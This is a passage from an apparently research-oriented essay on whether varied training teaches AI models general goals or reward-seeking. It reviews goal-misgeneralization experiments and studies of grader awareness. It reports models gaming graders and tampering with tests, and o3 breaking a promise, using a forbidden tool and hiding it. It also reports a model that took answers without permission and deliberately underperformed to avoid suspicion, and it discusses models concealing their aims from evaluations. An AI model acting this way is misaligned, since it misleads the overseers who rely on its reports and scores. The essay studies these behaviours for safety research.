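Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds in a different kind of task. They trained networks on sequences generated by Markov chains, which are sets of probabilities for moving among states, ten in this case, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them. Networks trained on between about 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains first learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which works for any chain, but eventually switched to memorizing. Above 7,000, the researchers expect the general method to last indefinitely.

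Their explanation of the lower threshold closely resembles the toy model. They describe the network's prediction as a mixture of the predictions of two internal circuits:

$$\hat{\pi} \approx \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b$$

Training shifts $\vartheta$ towards whichever circuit currently predicts better, and that circuit then learns faster and the other more slowly. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the losing circuit would have been better in the end.

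Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing the two learning speeds. When they slowed the learning of the general circuit, the lower threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. This is good evidence that the number of tasks needed can depend on learning speeds, as the toy model assumes. It also suggests that no single number will apply to every AI, because anything that changes the speeds will change the threshold.

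Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, include something like the missing cost term. They model the log-odds that a network will use the memorizing method instead of the general one as

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the amount of training and $D$ the number of tasks. $\Delta L$ is how much better memorizing does on the training data, and the term with $\Delta K$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each method needs, and fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' behaviour. The formula predicted that behaviour very accurately in three kinds of task, including a version of the regression problem.

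More tasks favour the general method because they make memorizing more complex, but more training favours memorizing. In a made-up case with $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\Delta L = 0.1$ and a complexity penalty of 20, memorizing overtakes the general method after 40,000 training steps. Doubling the penalty delays this to 160,000 steps.

Wurgaft and colleagues therefore dispute the idea that a network above the threshold will only move closer to the general method. In their regression experiments, networks that still generalized well were approaching the memorizing method faster than the general one, and might have switched to memorizing after much longer training. Networks with wider layers also memorized more, apparently because complexity held them back less. Raventós and colleagues likewise found that enlarging their smaller network raised its threshold. By analogy, a larger language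 model might keep a larger kludge of narrow motives, and so need more environments before a general motive replaced it. But it would probably also be better at predicting graders, which could reduce the number of environments needed.

The analogy has a serious weakness, however. The general method in these experiments is simple, and the networks tend to learn it early and then lose it during long training on a fixed set of tasks. Reward-seeking in the toy model instead starts out rare and needs time to spread. The experiments show that the number of tasks can determine which of two methods a network uses, but they provide little evidence about whether a rare method can displace a common one.

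Counting tasks can also be misleading, because it ignores how different they are. *Physics of RL* accounts for this by making transfer depend on distance. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats the spread of tasks as a separate kind of diversity. In its experiments, training tasks came from a cap around one pole of a sphere, and test tasks came from near the opposite pole. Networks succeeded on the test tasks only when the cap extended about 120 degrees from its pole. On a globe, that would cover everything north of 30 degrees south, or three quarters of the surface.

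### A general method is not a general goal

None of these networks had to acquire a new goal to generalize. Training rewarded accurate prediction throughout, and only the way they made predictions changed. Similarly, a programmer who stops memorizing fixes and learns to debug may still be working for the same reasons.

Above the threshold found by Raventós and colleagues, the networks used the general method even though memorizing would have produced a lower error on the training tasks. An agent that cared about its training score would have had a reason to memorize, if it could. Diversity led the networks to a method that works on new tasks, which is not the same as leading them to pursue whatever the training process measures.

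*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some evidence about goals themselves. Brown and Young trained 298 agents in one or two stages to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then gave each agent a choice between pairs of objects it mostly hadn't seen in training. A model with only a few hidden variables, which change in simulated training according to what earns reward, predicted the agents' preferences well. This suggests that simple models of how goals develop can be accurate, at least for simple agents. However, the study didn't vary how many environments the agents trained in.

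Brown and Young found that when an agent's second goal shared a feature with its first, such as a red ring after a red cross, training strengthened the agent's preference for the shared feature, and the agent came to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. They conclude that values an agent already has can prevent new ones from forming. If language models behave similarly, a motive that already earns reward in most environments, such as following instructions, could become stronger as training grows more varied and keep reward-seeking weak.

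## When varied training breaks a proxy, what takes its place?

Between 2022 and 2025, three groups of researchers trained small game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal, then found that more varied training usually taught the right one. Sometimes very little variation was enough. The agents are primitive by current standards, but these experiments are still the clearest examples of the intended goal replacing a proxy.

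### Coins, cheese and apples

Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to run right when the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The team also trained agents on levels where the coin sometimes lay elsewhere. When the coin was moved in just 2% of training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for it wherever it was. Moving it in a larger share of levels increased this further.

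In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) varied how far the coin could move. An agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level, so training didn't have to cover every test position.

Other proxies persist longer under varied training. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze. At first the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner, and then the researchers placed it at random within a larger and larger region around that corner. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that heading for the corner still brought the mouse close to the cheese, so the proxy failed often but did little harm.

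Shah and colleagues designed a game in which an agent moves around a grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent earns 1 point for eating an apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone. The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes.

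Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps. The agent trained only on short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and ate fewer apples than the agent trained on 200-step episodes. The 100-step agent behaved almost exactly like the 200-step one.

The grid, the rules and the scoring were the same for all three agents. Longer episodes helped only because they included stretches without monsters, when shields were useless. The short-episode agent had the information it needed, since it ate some apples and never earned a point for picking up a shield. But its preference for shields barely lowered its score during training, so training did little to correct it.

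An agent can also create the missing situation by getting better at its task. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back faster when more of them are left standing. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping as fast as possible and chopping sustainably both meant chopping more. Then it became skilled enough to clear the whole grid, earned almost nothing for a long time, and eventually learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where an empty grid stayed empty, the agent never recovered.

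### Training on the worst cases

As the break-even calculation showed, a proxy can survive if it rarely fails. Suppose a mouse always heads for the corner, and the cheese is there in 99 mazes out of 100. In the remaining maze the mouse loses 0.9 of a possible 1 point, so its average loss is 0.009. A second mouse looks for the cheese but is a little clumsy, and loses 0.02 in every maze. Reinforcement learning normally maximizes average reward, so it favours the first mouse.

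Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy called minimax regret training, which judges a policy by its worst level. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is how far it falls short of the best possible return there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Training then looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\, G(\pi;\theta)$$

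The corner-seeking mouse's largest regret is 0.9 and the clumsy mouse's is 0.02, so the clumsy mouse now does better, however rare the distinguishing mazes are. A policy that recognized each level and played it perfectly would have no regret on any level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training gets within $\varepsilon$ of this ideal, the policy's average return will also be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible when the mix of levels changes, even to only levels that used to be rare.

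In practice, a second program searches for training levels with high regret. A simple version stores the levels where the agent's regret has been highest and replays them. A more advanced version also makes small random changes to those levels to create similar ones.

The researchers compared these methods with ordinary random sampling in three maze games. The cheese usually lay in a corner in the first game and on a dish in the second, and in the third the agent had to collect keys to open chests. With random sampling, the agents pursued the proxy unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing in the corner and key games, or about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The most advanced method worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

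That result relied on a program that could calculate the best possible score for any maze. Without it, the researchers had to estimate the best score from the agent's highest score so far in each level. In the key game, chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely did well there by luck, and they underestimated its regret. The advanced method then did worse than random sampling. The same difficulty would arise in many of the tasks that language models train on, such as writing an essay, because no program can calculate the best possible score for them.

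A flawed grader would cause a different problem, because regret measures lost reward. Suppose a model can score 0.7 on a programming task by writing good software and 1 by exploiting a mistake in the tests. Writing good software then has a regret of 0.3. Minimax regret training searches for high regret, so it would select this task, and others where cheating earns more than the intended goal, for extra training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases like these.

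### Variety also builds skill

An agent trained in only one maze could memorize a sequence of moves. In a new maze it would get lost, and its goal would hardly matter. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a condition for goal misgeneralization because an agent has to be competent in new places before it can competently pursue the wrong thing there. The coin game's changing layouts taught the agents to jump obstacles and dodge enemies, and with these skills they ran straight past the coin.

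Variety also builds skill in language models. *Agent World Model* (2026) trained models to use software tools in artificial environments and tested them on other tool-use tasks. Training on 10 environments made performance much worse, while training on 100 improved it substantially and 526 improved it further. These results measure competence, so they don't show whether the models' aims changed. A developer who adds environments to make a model more capable may make it better at pursuing whatever aim it already had.

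### Was it the coin or the reward?

The agents that trained with moved coins came to pursue the coin, and the ones with long episodes came to pursue apples when no monsters were left. The target was reward, but the coin was worth 10 points in every test level, so going for the coin and going for reward were the same action. The tests could distinguish pursuing the coin from heading for the right-hand wall, but not from pursuing reward, so they don't show that a proxy gave way to the target.

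It is hard to see how they could have. Suppose the researchers had made the coin worthless and a crate worth 10 points. The agent saw only the picture on the screen, so it could not have detected the change and would presumably still have gone for the coin. For an agent like this, there may be no meaningful difference between wanting coins and wanting reward.

Even the agent's predictions of reward seem not to have depended on the coin. The training method used an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. In agents that had never seen a moved coin, the critic's estimate was highest next to the end wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to it. The actor didn't share the critic's proxy. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran on through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place where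 the critic's estimate was highest.

One of Shah and colleagues' examples comes closer to a real test, because the agent's inputs included its past rewards. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. During training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead of it, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then introduced a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following even though it was losing points, and it did far worse than an agent moving at random. An agent that cared about reward and could use those inputs would have stopped following.

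The team that built this agent has suggested training with a wider range of partners. If that worked, the result would be hard to interpret, because the agent might have learned either to follow only competent partners or to watch its score and change course when the score fell. Watching the score looks like the easier way to tell a good partner from a bad one, so varied training might well produce an agent that responds to reward here. But that would be because the agent could see its score, and a language model usually can't.

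### What stays the same for a language model?

Language models can be tested in ways the coin agents couldn't, because someone can tell a language model, truthfully or not, that its coin is now worthless. Researchers can therefore ask which of the things that stay roughly constant across its environments it has come to pursue. Reward is one. Others are passing whatever check the model can see, winning approval, completing the task and following instructions. For each of these, there are situations in which pursuing it and pursuing reward call for different actions:

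| Possible aim | Separating situation | What this aim leads to | What reward-seeking leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the visible check | The model can see a faulty set of tests but believes that a hidden, correct set decides the score | Code that passes the faulty tests | Code that passes the hidden tests |
| Approval | A reviewer would like a wrong answer, but the model believes that only an answer key counts | The reviewer's answer | The answer in the key |
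| Completing the task | The model can finish only by breaking a promise to be honest, and believes that the grader rewards honesty | A broken promise and a finished task | A kept promise and an unfinished task |
| Following instructions | The user asks for an odd number, but the model believes that the grader rewards even ones | An odd number | An even number |

Højmark and colleagues used versions of the last two situations. Each works only if the model believes that the grader and the other party disagree. A model that wants to please users may hear that graders reward a certain style of code, assume that users like it too, and adopt it to please them.

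Some of these aims lead to reward less consistently than others. A mathematics problem usually comes without its answer key, so the model may have no check to see. When a program runs the tests, nobody's approval affects the score. Varied training should therefore make satisfying a visible check and winning approval unreliable ways to earn reward, much as moving the coin made running right unreliable. Completing the task and following instructions are much harder to train away, because they fail to earn reward only where the grader makes a mistake or rewards something the request left out.

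The list could also be incomplete. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an early large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as "x + y − 3". In each one, the computer asked the user for the two unknown values and then gave the answer. When then given "6 + 2", the model tended to ask a pointless question first, such as "What's 6?". Every example had included a question before the answer, and the model treated asking one as part of the task. The experiment used no reinforcement learning, but training environments can share accidental features in the same way. According to Shah and colleagues, the main difficulty with using diversity as a remedy is working out in advance which kinds of diversity will matter.

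### Thousands of environments, a few kinds of grader

Companies have been building environments quickly. For an article published by the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the startups that supply them. They describe an environment as the set of actions a model can take and the files, websites or programs those actions affect. A task adds a prompt and a grader. Examples include fixing a bug in a software project, finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb, and building a table in a copy of Excel. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make, and Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year.

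According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had an AI agent create 1,827 environments, each with its own tools and tasks, in addition to environments for web search, data analysis and software repair. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training on debugging, terminal commands, web development and general tool use. *Agent World Model* provides 1,000 artificial environments with 10,000 tasks in total. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), by September 2026 DeepSeek was also building environments from its employees' real work, including cases where they had reported that the model failed.

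These counts aren't really comparable. Barber and Denain found that people use "environment" for anything from a single coding task to an imitation spreadsheet program that supports hundreds of tasks. The environments can also have very similar underlying designs. All 1,000 in *Agent World Model* are programs backed by a database, and the model operates them through a common interface.

There are far fewer kinds of grader. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) divides reinforcement learning for language models into three main types: human feedback, answers that a program can verify, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model uses to judge a response. Barber and Denain's interviewees mention unit tests (small programs that check whether code works), reference answers, and language models with rubrics. Xiaomi used unit tests to reward its coding agent across eight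 programming languages.

Whether this counts as little variety depends on how you describe it. Every set of unit tests checks for something different, and every rubric can have its own criteria, so a model that had learned a fixed list of things to check for would keep failing. But the aim of making tests pass would suit every coding environment. By that standard, thousands of environments could vary what earns reward in only a few ways.

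Developers also work hard to remove situations that favour reward-seeking over doing the task. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved". DeepSeek has several agents attempt each new coding task, then has another look for errors, mismatches between the instructions and the scoring, and ways to cheat. The better these checks work, the less often a model can gain by thinking about the grader instead of the task. The need for so much checking suggests that many new tasks are flawed, and some of these presumably get through.

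Another common practice, choosing tasks that the model passes only some of the time, may favor general motives. Developers do this because a model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts score the same. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. As familiar tasks are replaced with ones the model hasn't mastered, habits that worked on earlier tasks keep falling short. But a harder programming task usually still has unit tests, so aiming to pass them will work as well as it did on the easier task.

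### Reward's close relatives

Even if training became varied enough to remove every narrow aim, the model would not necessarily want reward. In Redwood Research's account, reward-seekers "aren't particularly privileged" among fitness-seekers, the wider group of models that pursue reward or something close to it.

A standard reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode. Another kind of fitness-seeker cares only about what will reinforce the action it is taking now. In basic reinforcement learning, that is the return, the sum of the rewards that come after the action, with later ones counting for less:

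$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less later rewards count. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the model can have 1 point now or 1.05 points ten steps later. The later reward counts as about 0.95 points for the current action, so a return-seeker takes the point now, while a model that pursues the highest total for the episode waits. However, language models usually get one reward at the end, and developers then generally count it equally for every step. The two aims then lead to the same behaviour, so adding more environments scored this way can't favour one over the other.

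A third kind is the influence-seeker, which will give up reward to keep its influence after training. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to distinguish it from a reward-seeker. The developers truthfully offer the model a very high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts, even though it knows the developers will probably retrain it afterwards, while an influence-seeker refuses because accepting would expose it. The test depends on the model believing the offer, and a model might reasonably suspect that the developers will interrupt it before it gets any reward.

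All three aims are simple and apply in every environment, and none requires the model to remember a further reason for scoring well. By contrast, a model that scores well only to gain power decades from now has to keep track of that goal. Redwood Research suggests that this extra reasoning might gradually disappear if it never affected anything in training.

Influence-seeking may even have an advantage, because a model's survival depends on testing as well as reward. Developers test a finished model and may retrain it or not release it. A reward-seeker that accepts the offer in an honest test fails, while an influence-seeker passes. If developers keep retraining until no model accepts, they might get a model with better aims or one that is better at hiding its aims. More varied evaluations would then strengthen selection for influence-seeking, since they give a careless reward-seeker more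 chances to reveal itself.

### One motive for each grader

Varied training may also leave a model with a kludge of narrow motives. If all the graders in training were unit tests, answer keys or language models with rubrics, three motives might be enough to score well: make the tests pass, find the answer that the key would contain, and impress the judge. New environments with the same kinds of grader would reinforce these motives without exposing any weakness in the arrangement.

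The break-even calculation applies here too. Suppose the kludge's three motives suit 98% of tasks, and it loses 0.5 on each of the other 2%, where the grader is unfamiliar and it has no suitable aim. Its average loss is 0.01. A reward-seeker that did every task perfectly, except for losing 0.02 each time to the extra effort of working out how the grader behaves, would do worse. If the share of unfamiliar graders rose to 5%, the kludge's average loss would be 0.025 and the reward-seeker would do better. A model can gain by reasoning directly about what will score well when the grader is unfamiliar, as the novelty argument against kludges implies.

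Some tasks also have two graders. A programming task might combine unit tests with a judge that marks down code written just to pass them. A model with separate motives for passing tests and impressing judges must balance them, and the right balance may differ from task to task. The more often developers combine graders in different proportions, the harder it should be for a model with fixed motives to score well.

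A kludge also needs some way of determining which motive applies. The model could respond to surface features, such as a folder of tests, without having any concept of a grader. Or it could work out who or what will score the answer and choose the motive to suit, which would be a kind of reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues' definition. To distinguish the two, someone could give the model a folder of tests and convince it that a judge will score the answer without running them. A model that responds to surface features would still try to pass the tests.

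So the line between a kludge and a reward-seeker may not be sharp. A model might begin with separate habits for each kind of grader and gradually rely more on working out which kind it is facing. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can depend on context, so that a model might, for example, do it on programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

### Why more variety doesn't penalize reward-seeking

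Moving a few coins corrected agents that ran right, and a stretch without monsters would have corrected the agent that hoarded shields. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during o3's training. They point out that new environments may not correct a reward-seeker this way, because a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly keeps scoring well.

Minimax regret training doesn't help either, because a perfect reward-seeker earns the highest possible reward on every task and so has no regret to reduce. The theorem guarantees nearly the best possible reward under any mix of tasks, and such a model already achieves this.

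Real reward-seekers make mistakes, though. Suppose developers add 100 environments, 90 with accurate graders and 10 with exploitable ones. A model that just does the work well scores 1 in each of the first 90 and 0.6 in each of the other 10, for an average of 0.96. A reward-seeker scores 1 in all 10 exploitable environments, but in five of the accurate ones it tries to exploit a fault that isn't there and scores 0. Its average is 0.95, so training slightly favours the model that does the work. If the reward-seeker learns to make this mistake in only two environments, its average rises to 0.98 and training favours it instead.

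When a reward-seeker scores poorly because it misjudged a grader, training can correct its beliefs about graders of that kind without weakening its interest in reward. Additional environments then teach it to predict graders better. Similarly, when developers train directly against bad behaviour, the model may learn that graders punish that behaviour in those settings, and continue it elsewhere.

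Developers who want to use variety against reward-seeking may do best to make graders' mistakes rare and hard to predict. When a model met an unfamiliar grader, its best guess would then be that good work earns a good score. Reasoning about the grader would lead it to the same answer as reasoning about the task but take longer, so even a small penalty for long reasoning would favour a model that reasoned only about the task.

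## What have language models trained this way been found to do?

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check whether a model thinks about its grader. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked this in o3. They compared versions of the model from a period of reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training.

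In tabletop games, players metagame when they choose a move using knowledge from outside the game. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say a model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the story in its prompt. When given an impossible programming task, for example, o3 reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work.

### Reasoning about graders

An AI monitor flagged metagaming in the model's reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also separately counted reasoning about being in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers want. Such reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment evaluations, although this training included no alignment environments. It stayed at zero throughout on capability evaluations. Metagaming overall rose on both kinds of evaluation and in games.

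Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also didn't become significantly better, when asked afterwards, at telling evaluations from real use, so it may only have become more inclined to think about evaluation.

The incentives in the prompt also affected the model's awareness of evaluation. In one scenario, this awareness rose during training when scoring above a threshold would block the model's deployment, but did not rise significantly when scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

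Successful reward hacking remained very rare across o3's training environments during this period. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that training reinforced thinking about the grader because it led to successful cheating. Such thinking may instead have helped in legitimate ways, such as by leading the model to handle cases that hidden tests might cover.

Safety training had mixed effects on o3. Between the end of capabilities training and release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log scenario, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on the impossible programming task, and it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the scenario where a high score would block deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether the large fall in the log scenario meant that the model had better motives or had stopped mentioning the grader.

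Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of model turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. The samples came from different models, so these rates can't be compared with each other or with those for o3.

A model that metagames isn't necessarily seeking reward, because it can think about its grader and still do what the user wants. A model can also act on a belief about the grader without mentioning that belief. To measure reward-seeking, researchers need to know whether the model would have acted differently if it had held a different belief about what the grader rewards.

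### Changing what a model believes

Højmark and colleagues tested this by changing the model's beliefs. The test where o3 returned an even number instead stated the grader's preferences in the prompt, which may make a capable model suspect a trick. GPT-5.5, for instance, recognized a contrast between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test, and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

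They therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which puts the belief into the model through further training:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which some claim is true. One such claim is that OpenAI's automatic graders give higher scores to programs that use list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, instead of longer for-loops.
2. A language model extracts individual facts from the description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers.
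3. The researchers train the model they are testing to predict these documents, much as it learned to predict text in pretraining.
4. They then give it programming tasks that don't mention the claim, and count how often it uses list comprehensions.

The documents describe what graders reward but never show an AI model acting on that knowledge. If they did, the model might just copy the behaviour it had read about.

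Teaching a model a single belief was not enough to identify its motive. A model that learns that graders reward comprehensions and begins to write them might want to please the grader, or it might assume that users like comprehensions too. In early experiments, the team trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

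The solution was to teach each model two opposed preferences, which is why the method is called contrastive. One copy of the model learns that the grader, $G$, prefers a feature $f$, while another party, $D$, prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the copy's programs have the feature. If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always writes comprehensions out of habit has a gap of zero, because its beliefs make no difference. If it sides with the other party, the gap is negative.

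The team used three coding style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The grader was set against users of AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation.

Percentage points can mislead when a feature is already very common or very rare, so for most comparisons the team used log-odds:

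$$\text{gap in log-odds} = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ is the first copy's rate and $R_2$ is the second's. On this scale, two changes are the same size if they multiply the odds by the same factor. For example, a rise from 50% to 60% is the same size as a rise from 90% to about 93%, because each multiplies the odds by 1.5.

### Does the method find the right motive?

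To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters. One learned to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified the party that each version had learned to please. The version trained to please the grader had an 81-point gap in the grader's favour when users preferred the opposite style.

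The results were less clear for the version that pleased users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b also leaned towards the grader, and training may not have fully overcome this. A fixed bias like this, or documents that happened to make one party more convincing, could distort the size of any single gap, but they are much less likely to explain why the gap changes between versions of the same model that read the same documents.

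Another weakness of the validation is that the three versions learned whom to please from relatively few examples. Højmark and colleagues think this probably taught them surface patterns. A model that develops a motive over a long run of reinforcement learning might behave differently.

### The grader's growing influence on o3

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions, for a total of 144. Each copy then did 14 coding evaluations. Four came from the validation, and the other ten placed a small programming task inside an ethical conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor. For this measurement the researchers looked only at coding style, not at what the model did about the conflict.

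Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. For each of the three, the estimated probability that the gap had grown rounded to 1.000. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that o3 became more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to anyone whose preferences it had read about.

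The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on a set of longer programming exercises. On one evaluation that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader had gained relative to users was 0.171, so the gap probably shrank.

### Promises

Because quotation marks matter little, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards completing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only with a forbidden tool. To get the access it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool.

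| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It also reasoned that the grader runs tests, and that these would fail if the model kept its word. It made the promise, used the tool and didn't tell the user.

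The 87% figure was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion did little to make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty had a large effect, making it keep its promise nine times out of ten. By default, the checkpoint seems to have acted as though only finishing the task would be rewarded.

At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest regardless of who wanted it. This may partly explain why the early checkpoint's two copies differed so little, although the late checkpoint was trained on the same documents and its two copies behaved very differently. The team found a similar pattern in a second scenario, in which the model had to falsify a report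 to succeed.

### Models that learned to exploit tests

Redwood Research supplied two models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood had trained them separately to write programs, rewarding any solution that passed the tests, and both learned to tamper with the tests.

In the gpt-oss-120b version, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points before this training to 86 points after it. The documents that instilled the beliefs never mentioned tampering with tests, and using comprehensions was unrelated to the exploit. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the model had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy graders. A habit of tampering with tests wouldn't by itself make a model change its coding style to suit graders.

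The gap for Kimi rose only from 2 points to 15, and Kimi showed no clear increase on one of the four evaluations. Redwood Research had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more deeply and reasoned about reward more openly. But Kimi may also have responded less because the documents concerned OpenAI's graders and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company, and because it rarely recalled some of the planted beliefs.

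### Other explanations for the rise in o3

Later checkpoints did mention the planted beliefs more often. In the ten scenarios with ethical conflicts, about 1% of the answers with the longest reasoning mentioned these beliefs at the early checkpoint, compared with 11% at the late one. A model can't follow a preference it doesn't recall, so this difference alone could widen the gap.

To test whether better recall explained the trend, Højmark and colleagues looked only at answers in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each of the three opponents. But very few answers from the early checkpoint met this condition, at most 1.1% in any of the ten scenarios. The result makes it unlikely that better recall explains the whole trend, but it doesn't show how much of the trend recall does explain.

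Longer answers didn't explain the rise either, because it also appeared among answers of similar length. When asked directly, every checkpoint could accurately state what the documents had taught it about the grader. The rise may have occurred because graders are more closely connected with programming than users or company leaders are, so a model that gets better at programming also thinks about graders more. The team suggests testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but hasn't done so.

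The results come from a single training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also compares only the parties that the researchers chose, so something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence o3 more than the grader does. A small gap is also hard to interpret. The team had to adjust its documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a new model might show no gap only because it hadn't adopted the beliefs.

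### What Anthropic found inside its models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. The company judged that this had "only modest behavioral effects" but thought the trend worth watching. Early versions of the model guessed what a hypothetical grader would check and adjusted their work accordingly. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

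According to a summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card by the company Digital Applied (2026), the equivalent figure for that model was about 24% in coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit. In 6% of episodes, the hidden reasoning was actively exploitative. The two models' rates aren't directly comparable, because the Fable 5 figure covers only the riskiest environments. In those environments, grader awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work, such as how much it hedged or emphasized its transparency, rather than the code itself.

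Fable 5 provides stronger evidence that thinking about graders can increase a model's reward. Højmark and colleagues describe how Anthropic used probes, simple tools that read information from a model's internal activity, and found that the model distinguished more exploitable environments from less exploitable ones, increasingly so over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. For selection to strengthen reasoning about graders, that reasoning would need to increase reward, as this result suggests it does. However, this kind of intervention can also disrupt abilities unrelated to graders.

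An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, gained access to the correct answers for a task without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Giving up some of its score to avoid attention looks more like another kind of fitness-seeking than simple reward-seeking, unless the model expected to lose all its reward if caught.

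### Different behaviour in different settings

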